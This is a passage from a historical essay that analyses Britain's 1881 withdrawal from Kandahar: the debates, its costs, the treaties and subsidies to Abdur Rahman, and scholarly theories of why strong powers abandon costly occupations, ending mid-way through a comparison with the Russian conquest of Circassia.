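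The timing supports him. According to Stanhope, the government made withdrawal to the old frontier its eventual aim about three weeks after taking power. In September most of the viceroy's council still backed the policy they had followed under Lytton. Ripon disagreed, and Hartington decided not to ask for the council's formal opinion because he knew it would be divided. According to Hansard, a despatch from India reached MPs just as the Commons debate began, and some council members' opinions arrived only after the vote.

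Bryce, who spoke after Balfour, largely accepted the charge and was proud that the government was keeping its election pledges. He listed these as ending unjust wars as soon as possible, giving up needless annexations, keeping India safe by keeping its people contented, and no longer looking for imaginary dangers. He did not claim there had been a specific promise about Kandahar, but the government could hardly have kept the city and claimed to be honouring those pledges.

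Bryce also accused the Conservatives of wanting Kandahar as something to show for the lives and money they had spent. They had not asked for it in the Treaty of Gandamak in 1879. Stanhope had addressed that point when he opened the debate the day before, saying that Britain had not needed the city while Yakub Khan ruled a united and friendly Afghanistan. That was a fair answer, but it does not rule out Bryce's explanation.

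Northcote objected that Britain could not safely govern 250 million people by changing its policy after each general election. Fawcett thought a great merit of the new Parliament was that ordinary British voters had been able to help end an injustice.

### The votes, and the part cost played

The Lords voted against the government by 165 to 76. The Spectator described this as almost strictly a party vote, with only three Liberals voting against their party. On 25 March the Commons backed the government by 336 to 216. Neither vote changed the plan to withdraw. Four days before the Commons vote, Enfield had told the Lords that Abdur Rahman had accepted Kandahar, that his troops should arrive early in April, and that the arrangements for the British withdrawal were complete. Balfour called the debate hollow because ministers had already made the withdrawal irreversible.

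The £1.4 million estimate cannot have caused the decision, because Hartington did not present it to Parliament until early 1881, and ministers had made withdrawal their aim the previous May. The rising cost of the war may have influenced them, since the warnings from India came in April and May 1880, just as the Liberals were taking office. Fawcett later said that the £9 million error had shaped his fears about Indian finance, but nobody in these debates said the error had settled the question of Kandahar.

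The Liberal MP Reginald Brett argued that money could not have settled the question, because £2 million a year, though inconvenient, would not stop any government from doing what it thought necessary for public safety. Hartington promised to reconsider if anyone could prove that Kandahar would make India much more secure, though he did not expect anyone to. Haines and Napier expected high costs and still wanted to stay. Supporters and opponents of withdrawal disagreed most about what Kandahar was worth.

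Cost was therefore more a justification for leaving than the cause, but it did matter. Staying meant losing somewhere between £475,000 and £1.8 million a year, so anyone who wanted to stay had to show that Kandahar had great strategic value. The Liberals thought it had little, and some of them believed the occupation was making India less safe. They also thought the war was unjust, so they might have left even if the province had paid for itself.

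A Conservative government facing the same costs would probably have stayed longer. Even so, former Conservative ministers were reluctant to ask for permanent occupation. In his motion, Stanhope said only that withdrawal was against India's interests "in the present critical state of affairs". Hamilton suggested finishing part of the railway and keeping a garrison there until Britain had found a friendly ruler.

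Hartington replied that a temporary occupation would require Britain to build barracks and fortifications, complete the railway and make agreements with the neighbouring chiefs, and that each of these would make it harder to leave. Some Conservatives cheered this, presumably because they wanted to stay permanently.

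## What did Britain keep, and what did the Afghans pay?

After its army left, Britain kept control of Afghanistan's foreign relations, the districts of Pishin and Sibi, and the Khyber Pass, all of which it had demanded in the Treaty of Gandamak in May 1879. The Afghans governed themselves at home, but under a ruler who used British money and guns against his rivals. They did not recover an independent foreign policy until 1919.

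### The Treaty of Gandamak

Yakub Khan signed the Treaty of Gandamak while British troops occupied much of his country. *Traité de Gandamak*, from Documents de droit international, contains all ten articles. Article 1 declared perpetual peace, and Article 2 required the Amir to pardon everyone who had dealt with the British army.

Article 3 mattered most to Britain. The Amir agreed to follow British "advice and wishes" in his relations with foreign states, and not to make agreements or go to war with them without Britain's consent. In return, Britain would support him against foreign aggression with money, arms or troops, whichever it thought best. Any troops it sent would go home once they had repelled the invader.

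Article 4 placed a British representative in Kabul and allowed Britain to send agents to the Afghan frontiers. Article 5 made the Amir responsible for their safety and barred them from interfering in his internal government. Articles 6 to 8 dealt with trade, roads and a telegraph line from Kurram to Kabul, which Britain would build and the Amir would protect.

Under Article 9, Britain gave back Kandahar and Jalalabad but kept control of the Khyber and Michni passes and of relations with the tribes around them. It would also administer Kurram, on a southern route to Kabul, and Pishin and Sibi, on either side of Quetta. These "assigned districts" legally remained Afghan, and the Amir would receive any revenue left after Britain had paid for their civil administration. Article 10 promised him a subsidy of six lakhs of rupees (£60,000) a year.

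The treaty worked for little more than three months, until the murder of Cavagnari, who had signed it for Britain. British officials explained new terms to Abdur Rahman at Zimma in the summer of 1880. Qatar Digital Library's *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads relating to India* (1933) records that these terms again gave Britain control of foreign relations and the passes. Pishin, Sibi and Kurram would no longer be part of Afghanistan, so the Amir lost both his legal claim to them and their surplus revenue. But Britain no longer insisted on a resident envoy in Kabul.

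| Subject | Gandamak, May 1879 | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign relations | Under British control | Under British control until 1919 |
| British envoy in Kabul | Required | Dropped |
| Khyber and Michni passes | Under British control | Under British control |
| Pishin and Sibi | British administration, surplus revenue to the Amir | British; annexed in 1887 |
| Kurram | British administration, surplus revenue to the Amir | Handed to local tribes in 1880 |
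| Kandahar | Returned to the Amir | Separate in 1880, returned in 1881 |
| Trade | Separate treaty within a year | No agreement |
| Yearly subsidy | £60,000 | None at first, £120,000 from 1883, £180,000 from 1893 |

Britain got very little of the trade it had wanted. By the early twentieth century, the Afghan government banned exports of wheat, clarified butter and horses, kept a monopoly on almonds and charged heavy duties on imports, according to the Imperial Gazetteer of India's *Baluchistan*.

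### Why Britain stayed in Pishin and Sibi

The Liberal government had meant to give up Pishin and Sibi too. According to Hansard, Edward Stanhope told the Commons in March 1881 that ministers had postponed this at the request of the Government of India. Charles Dilke, replying for the government, said the plan had never included Quetta, because it was in Baluchistan, not Afghanistan.

According to Stanhope, the viceroy's council was utterly opposed to leaving Pishin. Robert Sandeman, the British agent in Baluchistan, also opposed it and complained of "the fatuity of the proposal to violate obligations publicly and officially assumed". He believed the country between Pishin and Sibi had begun to prosper under British rule, though he was judging his own work. Several War Office intelligence officers saw no need for Kandahar but wanted to keep the Pishin valley, and Donald Stewart agreed with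 them on purely military grounds.

In May 1881, a month after the last troops had left Kandahar, Stanhope asked whether ministers had ordered the evacuation of Pishin. Hansard records Hartington's reply that they had asked the Indian government to explain why it kept such a large force in the two districts, but had also extended its freedom to choose when to leave. The Indian government never chose a date. In 1887 it annexed both districts, for what a minister later described in Hansard as "administrative purposes".

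Hartington had warned that even a temporary occupation of Kandahar would be hard to end. Much the same happened in Pishin, with his permission. Ministers would have had to reverse a public commitment to keep Kandahar, but they could keep Pishin by putting off a decision.

Britain did not want every district it took from the Amir. Its troops left Kurram in 1880, and the local Turi tribes took over. Abdur Rahman did not get Kurram back, and in 1894 he agreed on a frontier between it and Afghanistan.

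### Was Sandeman's rule cheap?

Sandeman ran British Baluchistan from 1877 until his death in 1892, largely by paying tribal leaders to keep order. He gave headmen allowances to maintain followers and expected them to use these men to control their tribes. Village headmen collected the revenue, usually for 5 per cent of it, and tribes guarded most of the telegraph lines that crossed their land. Britain had paid the Khan of Kalat, who headed a confederacy of Baluch and Brahui tribes, 50,000 rupees (£5,000) a year under a treaty of 1854. It doubled this in 1876, and he accepted British troops, railways and arbitration in his disputes.

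According to a later official memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library, Sandeman's policy was mainly to interfere as little as possible with the Khan's own lands and to leave each chief independent in his tribal area. The memorandum credits tribal responsibility and customary law with saving Baluchistan from the unrest in other provinces.

This kind of government needed few officials. In 1904, according to the Imperial Gazetteer of India, 25 political officers and assistants and 32 local revenue officers administered more than 46,000 square miles, an area nearly as large as England.

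By the early 1900s the government had spent 110 million rupees on the railways, which is £11 million at ten rupees to the pound (the Gazetteer gives £7.3 million, because the rupee had fallen). At 4 per cent interest, £11 million would cost £440,000 a year, less whatever the trains earned. That is close to £475,000, the lowest estimate of the annual loss from holding Kandahar. Pishin was still cheaper to hold, because Kandahar would have needed a longer railway as well as its garrison. But all of Baluchistan's officials and subsidies together were only part of the cost.

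Most of this spending came after the decision to stay. Work on the railway towards Quetta stopped in 1880–81 and resumed in May 1884, according to Hansard, a few months after Russia took Merv. The line reached Chaman, on the Afghan frontier, in 1892. Cheap administration may have made it easier for ministers to leave the matter unsettled in 1881, but it does not explain the millions India later spent there, which paid for a position against Russia.

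The British had also paid chiefs before. Macnaghten paid the Ghilzai until 1841 and lost the road to India soon after he cut their payments. Sandeman may have had an easier task, because Baluch chiefs had more authority over their followers than Ghilzai khans did. An old encyclopaedia entry, *Sir Robert Groves Sandeman*, says his system suited Pashtuns less well than Baluch. This counts against using it at Kandahar, whose people were mostly Pashtun, although the British managed to govern Pishin, where most people were also Pashtun.

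Pishin's position probably explains more. It lay next to Quetta, where Britain already had a base by agreement with the Khan of Kalat. No Afghan prince marched on Pishin, while Ayub Khan and Abdur Rahman both wanted Kandahar. Pishin also gave Britain much of Kandahar's military value. According to Dilke, even Lytton had once written that an army holding Quetta could descend on the plains of Kandahar whenever it liked.

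Ordinary tribesmen may have lost some of their influence over their chiefs. Jahanzeb Rind, quoted in Lok Sujag's *Collaboration To Consequence*, argues that Sandeman's money, land and armed levies meant the chiefs no longer depended on their own people for power. Tripodi, in *British Policy on the North-West Frontier of India 1877-1947*, also links the small number of officials to greater tribal autonomy, but thinks the system's weaknesses mainly show modern governments what to avoid.

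### Paying Abdur Rahman

Britain gave Abdur Rahman far more than the ten lakhs it had first offered. By June 1881 he had received more than 39½ lakhs (about £395,000) as a gift, Hartington told the Commons. According to Hansard, 9½ lakhs of this, almost a quarter, was Afghan money that the British had found in the Kabul treasury in October 1879. Britain was also paying his governor at Kandahar 50,000 rupees (£5,000) a month, an arrangement meant to last six months.

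In 1883 the Government of India began paying Abdur Rahman 12 lakhs (£120,000) a year. Lord Kimberley, by then Secretary of State for India, told the Lords that the money was personal to him, and that he was to spend it on his troops and the defence of his territory. Kimberley added, according to Hansard, that Britain had no treaty or trade agreement with Abdur Rahman.

MPs asked what Britain was getting for its subsidy to the Amir, Abdur Rahman. J. K. Cross, the India under-secretary, answered that Abdur Rahman had agreed in 1880 to follow British advice in foreign affairs and had done so since. Asked whether any document recorded this, Cross said none did, and that a British agent had settled the matter with the Amir himself. Hansard's *Afghanistan the subsidy to the Ameer* also lists the arms Britain had sent since 1882, including 1,500 rifles, 1,000 carbines and almost a million small-arms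 cartridges. The rifles were muzzle-loaders, an older type than the breech-loaders used to defend Sherpur.

The subsidy was less than a tenth of the official estimate for garrisoning Kandahar. The second war had cost £23.4 million, enough to pay the subsidy for 195 years. Britain had to some extent tried paying an Afghan ruler before that war. According to Hansard, it gave Sher Ali arms and 12 lakhs of rupees in 1868–69. But he later received the Russian mission, so money alone had not kept Russia out of Kabul. Abdur Rahman had since seen Britain invade after that mission and Sher Ali lose his throne, so he had a better idea of what might happen if he broke the bargain.

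In 1893 the Indian official Mortimer Durand negotiated a frontier with Abdur Rahman, who promised not to interfere in Swat, Bajaur or Chitral and gave up his claim to Chagai, on the border of Baluchistan. Britain let him keep Asmar and gave him the Birmal valley. It also raised his subsidy to 18 lakhs (£180,000) and allowed him to import arms freely, according to the official account in the Qatar Digital Library. The agreement, reproduced in the South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Durand Line Agreement*, expresses a wish to see Afghanistan "independent and strong". Britain wanted a strong Amir, but he was not independent in foreign affairs, and the new line left many Pashtuns on the British side.

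### A stronger state and a harsher one

Abdur Rahman first used his army against Ayub Khan, who came back from Herat in the summer of 1881 and drove Abdur Rahman's governor out of Kandahar. Those who had warned that Abdur Rahman could not hold the city were briefly right. In September his troops retook Kandahar and then occupied Herat, according to the Qatar Digital Library. Within about six months of the British departure he held Kabul, Kandahar and Herat, the three cities that Roberts had wanted to keep under separate rulers.

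Britain helped keep Abdur Rahman's rivals out of Afghanistan. Yakub Khan lived in India until he died in 1923. Ayub Khan fled to Persia, tried and failed to return in 1887, and surrendered to a British general. He spent the rest of his life in India on a British pension.

Abdur Rahman then turned on people who had governed themselves under earlier kings. He put down a Ghilzai revolt in 1886–87 and a northern rebellion led by his cousin Ishaq Khan in 1888. He also moved Durrani and Ghilzai families north, which removed troublesome clans from their home districts and placed Pashtuns among the Uzbeks and Tajiks. By one count, he faced more than 40 rebellions in his 21-year reign.

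The Hazaras, a mostly Shia people of the central mountains, suffered most. They rebelled repeatedly between 1888 and 1893. Abdur Rahman's forces crushed them, sold many into slavery and gave much of their land to Pashtuns. Some writers claim that more than half of all Hazaras died or fled, but nobody can check this because there was no census before or after the war.

British help was only partly responsible for Abdur Rahman's campaigns against the tribes. Sher Ali had been building a regular army before the war, and Abdur Rahman had won Afghan Turkestan before Britain recognised him. He might well have tried to subdue the tribes without a subsidy, and Britain did not ask him to attack the Hazaras. But Kimberley had told the Lords that the money was for Abdur Rahman's troops, and it arrived every month, even when districts in revolt stopped paying taxes. Earlier kings had relied on the chiefs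 to supply fighting men, but a ruler with a paid army and British cartridges needed the chiefs much less.

### Counting the Afghan dead

No reliable total exists for the Afghans who died in either war. The British recorded casualties among their own soldiers. Many Afghan fighters were tribal volunteers who were not on any muster roll, so British officers estimated enemy losses from what they saw or what informers told them.

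Roberts's figure of at least 3,000 Afghan losses at Sherpur may be too high, like his estimate of the size of the army he faced. Even so, the battles of the second war must have killed several thousand Afghans. The total for both wars was certainly higher, but any exact figure would be a guess.

Civilian losses are even harder to count. British reprisals and precautions often harmed people who had not fought, including some who had helped the British. In 1842 the British destroyed the Kabul bazaar, and in 1880 they expelled some 12,000 people from Kandahar.

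Afghans who had worked with the occupiers were also in danger when the army left. Stanhope and Dilke discussed this in the Commons, but neither gave figures. Stanhope mentioned a rumour that Abdur Rahman had confiscated the property of Britain's friends in Kabul. Dilke answered that, apart from those who had already moved to India, few people at Kandahar had sided with Britain, and that Hindu merchants had not been harmed when the army left Kabul.

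Abdur Rahman's rule may have killed more Afghans than the second war did. Estimates of his executions alone go as high as 100,000, though that figure is very uncertain. Others died in the revolts and forced migrations. How many of these deaths resulted from resisting Britain depends on what another ruler would have done. Yakub Khan, for example, might have been too weak to conquer the Hazaras.

### Foreign control until 1919

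Britain never supervised Abdur Rahman closely. He corresponded with Persia, the Ottoman Empire and Germany, and issued pamphlets urging holy war against Britain and Russia. But he kept Russia out of Kabul, which was what mattered most to Britain, and Britain negotiated with Russia over his northern frontier.

The arrangement nearly caused a war in March 1885, when Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on that frontier. Britain had promised to help Abdur Rahman against unprovoked aggression and began preparing to fight. He was visiting the viceroy in India when the news reached him, and he did not press for war over the disputed land. He had good reason to be cautious, since a British army coming to his rescue would have marched through Afghanistan. Besides paying the subsidy, then, Britain had taken on the risk of fighting Russia for territory it did not govern.

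Abdur Rahman died in 1901, and his son Habibullah renewed the arrangement with Britain in 1905. Habibullah's son Amanullah took the throne in 1919, declared full independence and went to war with Britain in May. Britain, tired after the First World War, accepted Afghanistan's control of its own foreign policy in a treaty at Rawalpindi that August. It stopped the subsidy and kept the 1893 frontier. Documents de droit international dates the end of the Treaty of Gandamak to 1919, although the British control that ended that year rested on the 1880 understanding and later agreements.

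### What kind of success was it?

Encyclopaedia Iranica quotes a historian who thought Gandamak made the Amir "virtually a feudatory of the British Crown". That is a fair description of the Amir's position in foreign affairs, but it is misleading about Abdur Rahman's position at home, where he taxed, judged and fought his subjects without a British envoy watching him.

The Afghans had already secured self-government on paper in the treaty of May 1879. Britain promised not to interfere in internal affairs in Article 5 and returned Kandahar in Article 9. The fighting that followed Cavagnari's death got rid of the envoy and the trade terms, and Abdur Rahman later obtained a larger subsidy. But the fighting also gave Britain an opportunity to remove Pishin, Sibi and Kurram from Afghanistan altogether. The Afghans' gains were modest for another year of fighting, but they may still have been important,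 because Macnaghten had shown how far an envoy in Kabul could go in running a client ruler's government.

The Afghans were clearly worse off than before the invasion. In 1878 Sher Ali had controlled his own foreign policy and all three districts. The first war had ended better for them in this respect, since Dost Mohammad came home in 1843 without promising Britain anything.

Afghan resistance made it expensive to station an army in Kabul, and fear of a similar expense helped the Liberals argue against keeping Kandahar. Resistance added much less to the cost of what Britain kept. Britain paid a subsidy of £120,000 a year for a say in Afghan foreign policy, without keeping a garrison in the country. The passes and Pishin lay at the edge of India, where the British could supply their troops more easily and no Amir was strong enough to challenge them.

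## When does a costly occupation end in withdrawal?

A costly occupation ends in withdrawal when the conqueror expects to do better by leaving than by doing anything else, so high cost alone is not enough. Russia fought for decades to control the north-west Caucasus and got almost no revenue from it, but in the 1860s it expelled most of the inhabitants and kept the land. Britain could withdraw from Afghanistan more easily because it could leave the country to a ruler it was prepared to tolerate.

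### The condition for staying

A conqueror has reason to stay if

R + S − C > A − L

All five terms are yearly amounts that the conqueror expects in future. R is the revenue it collects from the territory. S is the territory's strategic value, which is how much it reduces the conqueror's losses elsewhere, for example by keeping a rival away from the conqueror's frontier. S can be negative, as Ellenborough thought it was in 1842. C is the cost of the soldiers, officials, forts and subsidies needed to hold the territory.

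A is the value of the conqueror's best alternative to governing the population directly, after paying for that alternative. L is the loss of reputation from leaving, spread over the years the loss lasts. Balfour had this loss in mind when he warned that India would need a bigger army if people stopped fearing Britain.

The condition excludes the cost of taking the territory, because the conqueror has spent that money whether it stays or goes. Governments sometimes take past losses into account anyway. Bryce accused the Conservatives of wanting Kandahar as something to show for their losses. If he was right, they had a reason to stay that the condition does not include.

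An invented example shows how the terms work. Suppose a province pays £20,000 a year in taxes, provides security worth £50,000 and costs £100,000 to hold. The conqueror loses £30,000 a year by staying. A client ruler would provide £40,000 worth of the same security for a subsidy of £15,000, a net gain of £25,000. Leaving would also damage the conqueror's reputation, a loss worth £10,000, so the net gain from leaving falls to £15,000. The conqueror would therefore be £45,000 a year better off leaving than staying.

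The table changes one thing at a time. All amounts are in thousands of pounds a year.

| Case | R | S | C | Value of staying | A − L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50 | 100 | −30 | 25 − 10 = 15 | Leave it to a client ruler |
| Richer province | 70 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 25 − 10 = 15 | Stay |
| Cheaper rule | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 25 − 10 = 15 | Stay |
| No suitable client | 20 | 50 | 100 | −30 | −25 − 10 = −35 | Stay |
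| Leaving looks very weak | 20 | 50 | 100 | −30 | 25 − 60 = −35 | Stay |
| Expulsion is practical | 20 | 50 | 100 | −30 | 35 − 0 = 35 | Expel the population |

Without a suitable client, the conqueror stays even though it loses £30,000 a year, because leaving would be worse. In the last case, it replaces the population with settlers, who pay £15,000 in taxes. It keeps all £50,000 of the strategic value, loses no reputation because it stays, and spends £30,000 on the settlers and a smaller garrison.

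If the population resists twice as hard and the cost of holding rises to £200,000, the conqueror has even more reason to stop governing these people. But it still prefers expelling them, worth £35,000, to a client ruler, worth £15,000. Resistance can change that preference only if it also makes expulsion more expensive, or if the people can offer the conqueror something better in return for leaving.

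### The alternatives

The value of a client ruler depends on how much support he needs. Shah Shuja needed a British garrison, so putting him on the throne saved Britain very little. Dost Mohammad and Abdur Rahman could hold Kabul without British troops, and Britain would have found it much harder to leave in 1880 without such a ruler.

A conqueror can also punish and then leave, as Pollock did in 1842. One punitive expedition costs much less than years of occupation, but the conqueror may have to send another whenever the threat returns. A successful expedition also makes leaving less embarrassing. The victories of September 1842 reduced L, which made it easier for Ellenborough to carry out the withdrawal he had already ordered, though they did little to make Afghanistan cheaper to govern.

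The third option is to kill or expel the population. This removes the people whose resistance makes the territory expensive to hold, but also the revenue they would have paid. It therefore suits a conqueror that wants the land or its location and has other people to settle there.

The main British decisions fit the condition reasonably well. Auckland stayed in 1841 partly because he expected C to fall. Ellenborough left in 1842, after C had risen and S had fallen. In 1881 the two parties disagreed mostly about S and L.

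But nobody could measure strategic value or prestige, so a historian can explain almost any decision afterwards by choosing suitable figures for them. The condition is more useful for comparing cases, where it helps identify what would have had to be different for Britain to stay.

### Outlasting the stronger side

A war can also lose a government votes, divide its cabinet and make it neglect its other plans. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains how a weaker side can win by making these political problems worse. It covers wars after 1945 in which industrial powers had overwhelming force and still gave up, including the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the American war in Vietnam.

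Mack starts from the fact that the weaker side cannot invade the stronger side's homeland. It can destroy an army in the field, but it cannot stop the other government from raising a new one. The weaker side is fighting an occupier on its own soil, so for its people the war is total. The stronger side's survival is not at stake, and its government has to weigh the war against everything else it wants to spend money on.

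The stronger side therefore never uses its full strength. At the peak of the Vietnam War, American troops there were about a quarter of one per cent of the American population. As such a war drags on, it brings higher taxes, more casualties and perhaps conscription, and people at home ask what they are getting for it. The weaker side has to avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses until opponents of the war prevail in the stronger country's politics, but it does not have to win battles.

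Battles matter mainly for their effect on that argument at home. The Vietnamese captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina were involved, but the defeat left the French government unable to continue the war. In 1957 the French army destroyed the rebel organisation in Algiers, but the army's use of torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and France left Algeria in 1962.

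Mack also described a dilemma for occupying armies, which he took from the guerrilla strategists Mao Tse-tung and Vo Nguyen Giap. An army that spreads out to control territory is weak everywhere, but if it concentrates, it leaves most of the country to its enemies. Sending more troops solves this problem but makes the war less popular at home. Roberts faced the military part of this dilemma in December 1879, when the revolt caught his columns scattered around Kabul. The government responded by sending him thousands more men.

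The political half of Mack's argument fits Afghanistan less well, because most of the soldiers who served and the taxpayers who funded them were Indians without a vote. Officials decided to withdraw in 1842, although British voters helped end the second war. Mack allowed for decisions like Auckland's and Ellenborough's, since he thought a long war would divide the ruling elite even where the public had no say. His example was Portugal, where officials who wanted closer ties with Europe had come to see the country's wars in Africa as an obstacle.

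He also recognised that some conquerors do not tire. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, partly because it saw both as a shield against invasion. Settlers fight harder than a distant government does because they stand to lose their homes and position, which, in the terms of the condition, makes their alternative to staying very poor.

Mack studied only a few wars, most of which the weaker side had won, and thought there were too few for statistical tests. He wrote that colonial powers in the late nineteenth century usually crushed resistance quickly and met little opposition at home. So he explained how the weaker side can win without claiming that it usually did.

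Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objected that we cannot tell from a country's strength how much it will care about a war. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics from 1899 to 1902 because it linked them to the sea route round the Cape, and that route to the defence of India. Auckland had used similar reasoning to link Kabul to the defence of India. A powerful state can persuade itself that a remote place is vital, and it will then accept a high cost of holding that place for as long as it believes this.

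### Can conquest pay?

Mack's argument is about the burden of war on the stronger side, while the political scientist Peter Liberman looked at what a conqueror can take. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he concluded that a ruthless conqueror could extract a large share of an industrial society's surplus wealth. This contradicted the common belief that modern societies are not worth conquering because their people will refuse to work for an occupier. His cases included Nazi Germany's occupation of western Europe, Japan's rule in Korea and Taiwan, and the Soviet domination of eastern Europe.

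Liberman thought modernisation made a population both richer and easier to coerce. Factories, railways and banks are valuable and stay where they are. People who live on wages and buy their food in shops have a lot to lose, and few can retreat to the hills. The conqueror can also give orders through existing ministries and police forces. The occupation then brings in high revenue at low cost, which makes staying more attractive.

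Afghanistan in the nineteenth century had hardly any of this, so Liberman's argument does not imply that Britain could have profited from occupying it, but it suggests that Afghan resistance succeeded partly because the country was poor and had little central government, and that a richer and better organised country might be easier to hold.

His best examples of extraction come from Germany's occupation of western Europe, which lasted only about four years, during a world war, before Allied armies drove the Germans out, so nobody knows how long the profits would have lasted. Soviet control of eastern Europe lasted more than forty years and collapsed in 1989, after Moscow made clear it would no longer use force to keep friendly governments in power. This suggests that conquest can pay as long as the conqueror is willing to be brutal, but that some conquerors eventually lose that willingness.

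### How often did the stronger side win?

Arreguín-Toft studied 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its chances improved greatly over time.

The early figures are the most relevant to Afghanistan. By a count of the wars in his appendix, the stronger side won 28 of the 32 that began before 1850 and 63 of the 78 that began in the second half of the nineteenth century, or 83 per cent overall. It won fewer than half of those that began in 1950 or later. He counted stalemates as defeats for the stronger side, so these figures, if anything, understate its success.

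Arreguín-Toft attributed the results to strategy. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians. He predicted that the stronger side would win when both sides used the same kind of approach, because nothing would offset its greater strength. When the approaches differed, he expected the war to last longer and the stronger side to lose patience.

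The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars with matching approaches, and the weaker side won 63 per cent of those with different approaches. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69. This supports his theory, but his appendix marks only 22 wars as having different approaches, of which the weaker side won 14. The appendix also lists Vietnam, the war he studied in most detail, as having matching approaches, although he says in a footnote that he classified it the other way.

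The larger difficulty is that a state can win a war without keeping the territory. Arreguín-Toft lists the first Afghan war as a British defeat and the second as a British victory, but Britain withdrew from Kabul after both. He also lists a British victory over the Ashanti kingdom of West Africa in 1874, when the British burned the capital and went home. Some defeats were temporary. The followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader, won the Sudan in 1885, but a British-led army took it back in the war of 1896–99.

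Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, criticised Arreguín-Toft for mixing guerrilla wars with conventional ones and for using simple cross-tabulations, which could not allow for other differences between the wars. They collected data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each involving guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. Great powers defeated the insurgents in nearly 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other states defeated them in 80 per cent of cases before the war and 33 per cent afterwards.

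Lyall and Wilson counted only wars in which the weaker side used guerrilla methods. In the nineteenth century, the great powers won these wars almost as often as those in Arreguín-Toft's broader list, so most of the people who avoided pitched battles still lost. This casts doubt on a popular explanation, suggested by Mack and others, that colonial armies won because their enemies fought them in the open, although some enemies did so, as at Sherpur.

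Lyall and Wilson's own explanation is that armies came to know less about the people they were trying to control. Before the First World War, armies got much of their food and transport from local people, by purchase or by force. Soldiers therefore dealt with local people constantly and learned who was who, which helped them reward and punish selectively. Later armies had fewer infantrymen and depended on vehicles, fuel and spare parts from home, so they learned less. Among the wars after 1917, the most mechanised armies were about 50 per cent less likely to win than the least mechanised, though the uncertainty range is 7 to 89 per cent.

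Lyall and Wilson tested the idea further by comparing two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The lightly equipped 101st Air Assault Division, with 20,000 soldiers, sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot. A force of 35,000 built around the heavily armoured 4th Infantry Division sent out about 169 a day, mostly in vehicles, and was less successful at gathering information. Lyall and Wilson call this evidence suggestive. They questioned only 25 soldiers and marines, and one of the two had served as a divisional planner in Iraq.

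Kabul in 1879 does not fit Lyall and Wilson's theory well. Roberts's army was living off the surrounding districts, as in their theory, but it still had little idea how large a revolt was gathering nearby. An army that takes food from people has a reason to learn about them, but it also gives them a reason to join its enemies, as happened at Maidan.

Several of Lyall and Wilson's other results are surprising given Afghanistan's history. Mountains did not make an insurgent victory more likely either before or after 1918. Being a foreign occupier made no clear difference to the chance of defeating an insurgency before 1918, but made success about 59 per cent less likely afterwards. Greater national power helped the government side only in the earlier period. Insurgents who received foreign aid or could shelter across a border did better in both periods, but no foreign power sent an army to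 help the Afghans against Britain or kept them supplied with arms.

On those measures, Britain should have had a good chance of subduing Afghanistan. Its withdrawals therefore probably had more to do with how little it stood to gain by staying, and less to do with the mountains or a special Afghan talent for war, than people usually assume.

The nineteenth-century figures are also incomplete. Lyall and Wilson found 105 cases before 1900 and said this was surely too few, because historians may have no record of groups that their conquerors destroyed completely. Leaving out these groups understates both how often the stronger side won and how dangerous it was to resist. But neither study includes places that nobody invaded because they looked too expensive to hold, and some peoples may have stayed free this way.

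Paul MacDonald's *Networks of Domination* (2014) gives more weight to local politics. He compares British conquests in India and Africa and argues that conquerors succeed when they have ties to cooperative local elites and their opponents are too divided to combine. A comparison of particular conquests cannot show how often the strong won, but his argument closely fits the events of 1841, when the stipend cuts broke Britain's ties to the chiefs and united them against the British.

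### The Punjab: a conquest worth keeping

Between its two Afghan wars, Britain faced a similar choice in the Punjab and chose not to withdraw. After defeating the Sikh army in 1846, it left the young maharaja, Duleep Singh, on his throne and put a British resident in Lahore to supervise the government. In April 1848 soldiers and a crowd killed two British officers at Multan, and a wider revolt followed. The British lost more than 2,000 men killed and wounded at Chillianwala in January 1849, won decisively at Gujrat in February and annexed the kingdom in March.

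Events in the Punjab before the annexation were much like those in Kabul in 1879. Britain then abolished the Punjab's throne, whereas in Kabul it looked for another client.

Revenue was the clearest difference. The Punjab's plains were full of settled farmers who had been paying land tax to Sikh officials for decades. Under British rule the province brought in well over £1 million a year, at least five times what Laing expected from Kandahar. This may not have covered the cost of the regular troops stationed there, but much of that expense was not new, because India had already kept a large army on the Sutlej to watch the Sikhs.

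The Punjab was also cheaper to hold than Afghanistan. It bordered British territory, and its army was a single organised force that could surrender. The Sikh soldiers handed in their weapons in March 1849, and the British soon began recruiting from the people they had defeated. During the uprising of 1857, troops from the Punjab helped them retake Delhi. A client government also looked like a poor alternative, since Britain had tried one in the Punjab for two years and ended up fighting a second war.

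Because all these terms favoured staying, we cannot tell from the Punjab which of them was decisive. The province's western edge is more helpful. Britain kept the fertile, mostly Pashtun Peshawar valley, but for decades it sent punitive expeditions into the surrounding Pashtun hills instead of trying to govern them. The conqueror and the period were the same, and the people were closely related, so courage or culture cannot easily explain the different treatment. The valley yielded taxes and was easy to reach, unlike the poor and rugged hills.

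In 1841 Nicolls hoped that revenue from the Punjab might help pay for the occupation of Kabul. By 1849 Britain held the whole of the Punjab, but it did not use the revenue to reoccupy Kabul.

### The north-west Caucasus: expulsion

The Circassians of the north-west Caucasus were also expensive to conquer. They lived in forested mountains above the Black Sea, had no king who could surrender for all of them, and fought Russia for most of the period from the 1820s to 1864. Like the Afghans, they offered a conqueror little revenue.

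Russia valued the region much more than Britain valued Afghanistan. It already ruled Georgia, on the far side of the mountains, and the Circassian coast was open to landings by the Ottoman Empire or Britain. The Crimean War of 1853–56 made that danger look real, although the allies gave the Circassians little help and let Russia keep the coast when they made peace.

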